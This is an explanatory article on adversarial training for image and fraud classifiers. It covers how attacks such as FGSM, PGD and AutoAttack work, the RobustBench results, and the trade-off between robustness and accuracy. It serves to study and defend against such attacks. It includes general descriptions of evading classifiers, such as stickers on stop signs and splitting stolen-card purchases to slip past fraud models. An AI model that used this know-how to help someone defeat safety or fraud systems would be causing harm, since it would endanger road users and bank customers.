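# Adversarial training and the safety of AI classifiers in transport and finance

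## What adversarial training is and why high-stakes uses call for it

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Engineers search for inputs that the model gets wrong and train it on them with the correct answers, repeating the search as the model changes. The aim is to make the model fail less often where mistakes have serious consequences, such as when a car has to recognise a road sign or a bank has to spot a stolen card. The method comes from research on image recognition in 2013 and 2014.

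The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, which assign an input, such as a camera image or the record of a card payment, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as stop sign or speed limit sign, genuine or fraudulent. With two classes, the model usually computes a single score and chooses the class by whether the score is positive or negative. A misclassification is an output that differs from the correct label. In detection tasks, it is either a false positive or a false negative. A false positive is an alarm when there is nothing to detect, as when a fraud model blocks a customer's genuine purchase. A false negative is a failure to detect something that is there, as when the model lets a thief's payment through. Banks and carmakers can make one kind of error rarer and the other more common by changing the score at which the model raises an alarm. In a car, a false positive may cause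 hard braking on an empty road, and a false negative may cause a collision.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In transport, the usual example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a classifier labels as a speed limit sign although any driver would still stop. In finance, a thief with a stolen card might split one large purchase into several small ones, made at hours when the cardholder usually shops, so that the bank's model scores them as genuine. The change can be slight, as with the sign, or substantial, as with the payments, but the correct label stays the same because the sign still means stop and the payments are still fraud.

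Judging a defence requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's design and all its internal numbers, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers assume a white-box attacker to test the worst case. Black-box attacks are harder, but recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

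The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. For images, researchers most often let the brightness of each pixel change independently by up to ε. On the common 0–255 brightness scale, ε = 8 means each pixel may become lighter or darker by about 3% of the full range.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Spammers were rewording messages to get past filters well before deep learning, and researchers had demonstrated such attacks on simple spam classifiers by 2004. More surprisingly, the neural networks then setting records in image recognition turned out to have the same weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried,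 on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though the alterations were too faint for a person to notice. They called these images adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero, so general fragility could not explain the failures. They described the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits but a directed search finds easily.

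Inputs altered to fool one model can also fool another. Digits altered to fool a heavily constrained linear classifier also fooled a neural network with two hidden layers 48% of the time, while random noise of twice the strength did so 5% of the time. The rate varied between models, and for two similar neural networks it was about 7% in one direction and 20% in the other. Transfer still gave attackers a practical method, because someone with no access to a bank's model can build a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real one.

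The same work included the first adversarial training of a deep network. The researchers mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. Error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with standard regularisation. They saw this gain only when they also generated adversarial versions of the network's internal signals. Each search for an adversarial example was slow enough to make larger experiments impractical.

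### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples work because many small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output. For example, a fraud model might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and flag a payment as fraud if the total is positive. It would catch a fraudulent payment that scores +0.5. But suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the payment goes through.

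Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of them cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03. A shift of 0.5 would be about sixteen times larger, which is very unlikely. This is why the digit classifiers still got half the images right under random noise, while much smaller directed changes fooled them.

In general, the attacker can shift the score by ε × the average size of a weight × the number of inputs. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on the change to each input, ε, stays fixed. A small colour photograph has more than 100,000 inputs.

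From this reasoning the three authors derived a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method. For any network, one can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient gives, pixel by pixel, the direction of change that would increase it. The attack takes one step of size ε in that direction for every pixel at once:

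altered input = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. This step is exactly the worst possible change for a linear model and an approximation, often a good enough one, for a deep network. In tests on digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. A type of neural network called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

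The linear account is in doubt as a theory of deep networks. A deep network built from standard components divides the space of inputs into many regions and behaves linearly inside each one. If linearity fully explained adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lay in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible cause, that models rely on patterns which predict the label but which human perception does not use. The arithmetic of the fraud example is exact for linear models. It is also a useful guide for producing attacks on deep models, but its success there does not establish why those attacks work.

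The fast attack made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked inputs, and generated new attacks against the current model throughout training. The maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from choosing hard inputs, not just from adding variety. The trained model's remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. The test also used the same one-step attack as the training, so the 17.9% is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a more persistent attacker.

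### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of ( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

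S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that does the most damage for a given image and weights. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep even that damage small. Keeping the label y the same inside the maximum assumes that no allowed change alters the right answer.

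Deep networks have no formula for the inner maximum, so the team searched for it with projected gradient descent, which amounts to the fast gradient sign method in many small steps with a correction after each. (Despite its name, the search climbs the loss.) One step of the search is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget. One round of training then goes as follows.

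1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels, and shift each image to a random starting point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and apply the projection.
3. Repeat the second step a set number of times. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the team used seven repetitions with α = 2 and ε = 8.
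4. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the original correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The attacks on the next batch target the adjusted model, so they adapt as the model changes. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, supports the fourth step. It implies that if the search has found the worst input, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on that input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, partly because the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

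Training on the one-step attack was inadequate for larger budgets. The fast method produces a narrow family of altered images, and networks learned to handle those while remaining defenceless against the multi-step search. Small networks that could learn digits well in ordinary training sometimes gave the same answer for every image when trained adversarially. On digits, accuracy also dropped sharply once the attacker's ε went slightly above the value used in training. With seven search steps, adversarial training needs about eight gradient computations for each weight update, where ordinary training needs one.

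If the inner maximum were exact, a tiny worst-case loss on an input would guarantee that no allowed change to that input could fool the model. But the search returns only the worst input it happened to find. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around a handful of images and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it isn't proof. Past failures of other defences are a reason for caution. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen published defences, though they count adversarial training among only three families of defence that have proved resilient. Because an attack can miss inputs that would fool the model, a model's robust accuracy,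 the share of test inputs it still gets right under a specified attack within the budget, always depends on how strong that attack was.

### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear model, the attacker's best move is known in advance, so we can see what adversarial training does to the weights. Let the label y be +1 for fraud and −1 for genuine, and let the model's score be w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model is right and increases as the score moves further from zero on the correct side.

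An attacker who changes input i by δᵢ changes the margin by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. With δᵢ limited to the range from −ε to +ε, the most damaging choice lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker can make that choice for every input at the same time. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·x + b) − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Since the loss depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls, the inner maximum is the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training with every margin reduced by this amount.

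In the fraud example, the absolute weights add up to 10, so ε = 0.1 takes 1.0 off every margin. The payment with margin 0.5 has a worst-case margin of −0.5, and its loss under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.47 to 0.97. Training can reduce that loss by increasing the raw margin or by shrinking the weights, and the balance between the two determines which inputs the model keeps using. Suppose one input, counted as positive when it points to the correct label, averages 0.05. A weight of 0.01 on it adds 0.0005 to the average margin but lets the worst-case change subtract 0.001. The weight therefore lowers the average worst-case margin, and training will tend to push it towards zero. But the input carried some real information about fraud, which is one reason adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

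Adversarial training resembles the L1 penalty, a common way to keep a model's weights small by adding the sum of their absolute values to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an L1 penalty applies no matter how well the model is doing, whereas in adversarial training the term sits inside the loss and fades away for inputs that already have a comfortable margin. In their digit experiments, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, while an L1 coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was already too strong for the network to learn properly.

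### Rare failures and the limits of ordinary testing

A model with 99.99% accuracy makes one error in 10,000 decisions, or 100 errors a day if it makes a million decisions a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the errors are, which the average accuracy doesn't show. For a bank, a hundred genuine purchases declined at random are a nuisance, but if the hundred errors are all missed frauds of one type, criminals have found a method that works every time. Similarly, a car whose errors all happen at one junction in low sun can have the same average accuracy as a car whose errors are scattered and harmless.

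Developers cannot list all the troublesome inputs in advance and check them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains in its introduction to the subject that people cannot always tell which inputs will look meaningfully different to a model. A network trained only on black-and white pictures of cats and dogs will probably still classify colour ones correctly, but pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make it fail.

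The usual remedy is to test the model on a large random sample, but the size of the sample limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A flawless test on 10,000 cases is still consistent with a rate of 3 failures in 10,000, or 300 a day at a million decisions a day. Supporting a claim that the model fails less than once in a million decisions takes about three million trials without a failure.

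In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this logic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. That is the best case. If the cars killed people at the human rate and the aim were to measure that rate to within 20%, the requirement would rise to 8.8 billion miles.

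Both figures also assume that the test miles resemble the miles driven later. Attackers break that assumption because they choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. A flaw that appears in one of a billion ordinary images can appear in every image an attacker submits, so no amount of random testing can bound the failure rate under attack.

Searching for failures avoids much of this work. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared the two approaches at DeepMind on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The finished systems failed too rarely for the researchers to learn from those failures directly; the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers instead trained a second network on records from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the same systems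 failed often. This network predicted how likely a failure was from the shape of the track or the starting pose. The researchers then drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the finished system on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the system failed.

| Simulated task | Random testing, attempts to first failure | Directed search, attempts to first failure | Reduction |
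|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

*Each figure is the median over five separately trained systems.*

For the humanoid, the search cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes spent training the predictor. Random testing was slow because the humanoid failed only once in 110,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more than the humanoid made in all of its training. A team that tested for as long as it trained could easily have concluded that the humanoid never fell.

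A search that favours hard cases will overstate how often failures occur, so Uesato and colleagues gave each failure less weight the more the search had favoured its starting condition. In the driving task, they needed 750 attempts to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, whereas random testing needed 11,000. The method assumes, as the group acknowledged, that a finished system fails in ways that resemble the failures of its weaker predecessors. The predictor would miss a wholly new kind of failure, and a simulator can only reveal failures it can represent.

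Once a search has found inputs that the classifier gets wrong, engineers can add them to the training data with the correct answers. This is adversarial training in the wider sense, which uses unaltered hard cases from ordinary use. People can also write hard cases by hand, as researchers have done for a language-model filter meant to block all text describing injuries.

### Two separate hopes

Advocates of adversarial training in high-stakes systems hope that it will make models better at resisting people who try to fool them and less likely to fail when nobody is trying. Researchers often call both robustness. For example, the definition in CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances, including under deliberate attack. Evidence that adversarial training helps a model resist attacks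 does not necessarily show that it makes other failures less common, or vice versa.

A model's resistance to real attackers depends on whether they stay within the threat model, and there are signs that many do not. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image without using optimisation. ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to check benefit claims, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later got fake driving licences past it by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of these attacks fits a limit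 of 8 brightness steps per pixel. A model trained within that limit might still resist them, but its robust accuracy is no reason to expect that it will.

The argument for using adversarial training against failures without an attacker is that it makes a model stop relying on faint, easily disrupted patterns, which rain or glare may also disrupt. In early digit experiments, adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. On harder tasks, however, it usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. A faded sign, or a loan applicant whose income comes from an unfamiliar kind of work, can also differ from the training data by far more than ε in many input values at once. Training against small changes may not help with such cases, and the only way to find out is to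 test the model on them.

### Certificates and certification

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee, sometimes with a stated probability, that no change within the budget alters a model's classification of a given input. In the linear fraud model at ε = 0.1, no attacker can move the score by more than 1.0, so every payment that scores above +1.0 or below −1.0 has a certificate. The payment at +0.5 has none, but at ε = 0.04 the largest possible shift is 0.4, so the same payment does have one. A certificate guarantees stability but not correctness, so if the model wrongly scores an honest purchase at +3, that mistake has a certificate too. Adversarial training alone gives a deep network no certificates. They require separate methods, which either average the model's answers over random noise or analyse the network's calculations mathematically. The latter are hard to apply to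 large networks.

Certification is a formal statement by an authority, an independent body or the maker itself that a product meets set rules. Those rules may cover brakes, paperwork or staff training without mentioning adversarial inputs. A car can therefore have every certification it needs even if no one has computed a robustness certificate for its cameras. A network may also lack legal permission to control anything, even with robustness certificates for thousands of images.

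## Image benchmarks: what a robust accuracy score shows

Most of the published evidence on adversarial training comes from models that sort photographs into classes such as frog, ship or truck. Researchers compare these models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started in 2020 and lists each model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy. The images, the perturbation budget and the attack are fixed. Fixing the attack matters most, because for years researchers tested their defences with attacks they chose themselves and reported robustness that disappeared under stronger attacks.

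### Why the field needed a standard attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year, all of which their designers had argued withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but attackers could no longer find them by following the gradient. Some defences passed the image through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed on every run, or chained so many computations together that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large.

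An attacker can get round these obstacles. Suppose a defence first cleans the image with a function g that changes it very little (g(x) ≈ x). The attacker runs the image through g as usual but leaves g out when computing the gradient, which gives a direction that is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six defences completely and one partly, while staying within the threat models the designers had chosen. Four of the seven, tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used on their own, compared with 47% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

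Scores can also come out too high by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in projected gradient descent, the multi-step search that most researchers used for testing. One was the fixed step size, which often left the search stuck. The other was the loss. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 3, the runner-up 2 and a third class 1. The usual loss converts these scores into a probability of 0.67 for the correct class. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient vanishes and the attack fails, although the network is no more robust than before. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that ignores such rescaling:

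loss = −(score of correct class − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

It equals −0.5 for the scores 3, 2 and 1, and also for 300, 200 and 100. A positive value means the attack has succeeded.

They combined this loss with three other ideas in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another:

1. A multi-step search on the usual loss, which halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
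2. The same search on the new loss, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
3. A search for the smallest change that alters the answer, in place of the most damaging change within the budget.
4. A black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so obfuscating them doesn't stop it.

Each of AutoAttack's four attacks runs only on the images that the previous ones failed on, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

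The measured size of an improvement still depends on the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module to an adversarially trained network. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.1% to 58.7% under a 20-step search, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack.

### What the leaderboard measures

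*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs as small as those in CIFAR-10, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On the two CIFAR sets, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of the full range, the same limit as ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. On ImageNet the limit is 4/255. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Researchers chose these limits because changes that small should not alter the correct label.

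The score is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues give an example in which that limit was far too high. The designers of one defence had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running its black-box part 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when its black-box part does noticeably better than its gradient-based parts, which suggests that something is blocking the gradient.

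The organisers also exclude three kinds of model that standard attacks cannot test reliably: models without usable gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image. The rule on randomness affects some recent work. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to each image and then smoothed it, both in adversarial training and in use. For one small network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when the attack averaged over the noise, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the randomness disrupting the attack. Judging by that stronger test, the remaining four points are a real improvement, and the method takes little computation to run.

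*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the official test, AutoAttack at 8/255, is too harsh because it alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so a real attack of this kind would rarely succeed. This is a reasonable objection if the attacker runs AutoAttack unchanged. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too, and researchers have bypassed many published detectors this way.

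### How much clean accuracy robust models give up

A paper that reports 87% clean accuracy for a robust model seldom gives the score the same network would have reached after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled that comparison in July 2026 for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The fairest comparison is with an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of network.

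| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy lost, in points | Loss with exact matches only | Leading model, clean | Leading model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

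*The leading model is the one with the highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison.*

The matching is rough. For about half of the models, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the figure for a related one. Using only exact matches makes little difference except on CIFAR-100, where only ten models qualify. On ImageNet every match is exact, but the ordinary accuracies come from the networks' original training recipes. Later recipes are better, so the comparison may understate the loss in accuracy.

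The gap grows if a buyer chooses a different architecture. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 has 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images, while the leading robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust model therefore gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, about thirteen times the ordinary model's 0.5%.

The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, but research has continued. Stalder and colleagues' largest network ranks second under AutoAttack, with about 35% of the training computation of the leading defences. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from diffusion models, the image generators that supply synthetic photographs for adversarial training.

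### Whether the loss is inherent

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but which are close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%, so it gets 24.7% of images wrong under attack. The paper's training method, TRADES, puts an adjustable weight on boundary error, so a developer can decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

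*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which a classifier has to give up some accuracy to become robust. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that lean only slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that goes by the sign of that mean is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the average to −0.03, and the same classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The shift is too small to flip the strong feature, which still agrees with the label 95% of the time.

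Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on these data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an untouched input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such misleading untouched inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It gives the attacked look-alikes the same labels, so it gets at most a fifth of those right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. More training data would not raise the 19% limit, because the limit follows from how the data are distributed.

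They also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training examples are scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but that it lowers clean accuracy once the training set is large enough. This fits the small gains Goodfellow and colleagues had seen on digits.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that photographs differ from this example. They found that pictures of different classes lie well apart in the standard image datasets, so the small region of allowed changes around a picture of a cat need not overlap with the region around a picture of a dog. They proved that a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust, as long as its output changes slowly near each image. They blamed the observed loss on training methods that either fail to make the output change slowly enough or carry over poorly to new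 images.

Both proofs can be right, since they concern different kinds of data. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) describes the same division in later theory, with an unavoidable trade-off in some simple settings and none where the classes are well separated. The reply by Yang and colleagues shows that a good classifier exists for these images, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that also work on new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

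Results since 2020 suggest that much of the early loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. In Bunzel's figures, the average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 60% in 2020 to 77% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved by less than one point. Over the same period, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 66% to 75%, and the leading model's clean accuracy rose from 91% to nearly 94%.

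More computation alone is unlikely to finish the job. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones it reads

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that they estimated. Growth in N and D shrinks the first two terms, but E stays. The formula helped them to train a model with 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy, three points better under attack than earlier models. It also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

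The ceiling may reflect problems with the test more than limits of the networks. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some were unrecognisable, and others now showed a different object, so the model's answer was arguably correct. If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The three researchers were a small panel and not impartial, since they were judging their own model's failures, but the result undermines the assumption that no change of 8/255 can alter the right answer on such small pictures.

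### Where people and robust models disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that ignore tiny changes to an image also categorize images more as people do. The researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and searched for images that one would confidently label, say, a lion and the other a race car. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like shapes and not just noise. It produced 1,008 images across eight classes. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

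Each classifier agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built to expose it (guessing would give 50%). The majority choice of the other people who saw an image matched a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the classifiers agreed with them close to 50% of the time.

This is partly due to the design. The two classifiers always give different labels, and a participant can agree with only one, so the four models must average about 50%. A single model could still have scored well above that if it had drawn the line between categories where people do, and the others would then have scored low. When Reznik and colleagues simulated that case, the matching classifier agreed with people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, but none of the real classifiers stood out.

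The researchers selected these images to cause disagreement, so the error rates do not represent everyday performance. On a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same four classifiers chose the right label out of 1,000 options between 71% and 80% of the time. Disagreement was less severe for 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, models with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more with participants.

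The experiment included no ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show that adversarial training makes models agree less with people. Earlier work on simpler images suggests the opposite, because people tended to agree with the robust model when researchers compared it with an ordinary one. Adversarial training constrains a model's outputs only within a small distance of its training photographs, and the new images lay outside that range.

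### Attacks and image changes outside the training budget

A model trained against one kind of change may have little protection against another. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on changes capped at each pixel gave only limited robustness to attacks with a different kind of cap. In a recent example, Stalder and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast version of adversarial training. It held up well against most of their attacks, but its accuracy fell to 20.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest overall change that fools the network.

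An attacker may also face a limit on the total change to an image but not on the change to any single pixel, which allows a few large alterations. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied how much such attacks depend on these large alterations. Against ordinary classifiers, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success when no pixel value could change by more than 32/255. Results varied more among adversarially trained classifiers, so a tester cannot rely on one limit to reveal the weak points of every model.

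Shifting or rotating an image is more natural, and it can change almost every pixel value by more than 8/255 without altering what the picture shows. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists both among the changes that still fool leading models.

The evidence on blur, noise and similar damage is more encouraging. Croce and colleagues found that models on their leaderboard with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on corrupted versions of the images and on newly collected ones. These models often had higher clean accuracy too, so some of them may simply have been better models overall. However, models trained with a per-pixel limit were generally worse than ordinary models at giving low confidence to images outside their known classes, which a car's classifier needs to do when the car meets an unfamiliar object.

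### What a buyer can infer from a score

If a supplier quotes 75% robust accuracy from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a buyer can believe that four good attacks all failed on 75% of the test images within the stated budget. The buyer can also compare the score with another model's if both were tested with the same images, budget and attack. A lead of a few points under AutoAttack is better evidence of robustness than a lead of ten points under an attack the supplier chose.

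Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. An average robust model on CIFAR-10 loses 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gets 53% of attacked images right, while an ordinary model gets almost none of the attacked images right. If every error is equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than about 12% of all images are under attack. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one image in 700. This calculation is the best argument for adversarial training in high-stakes uses, and it also explains why a company with few attackers might reasonably choose not to use it. It assumes that attackers change images no more than the benchmark allows.

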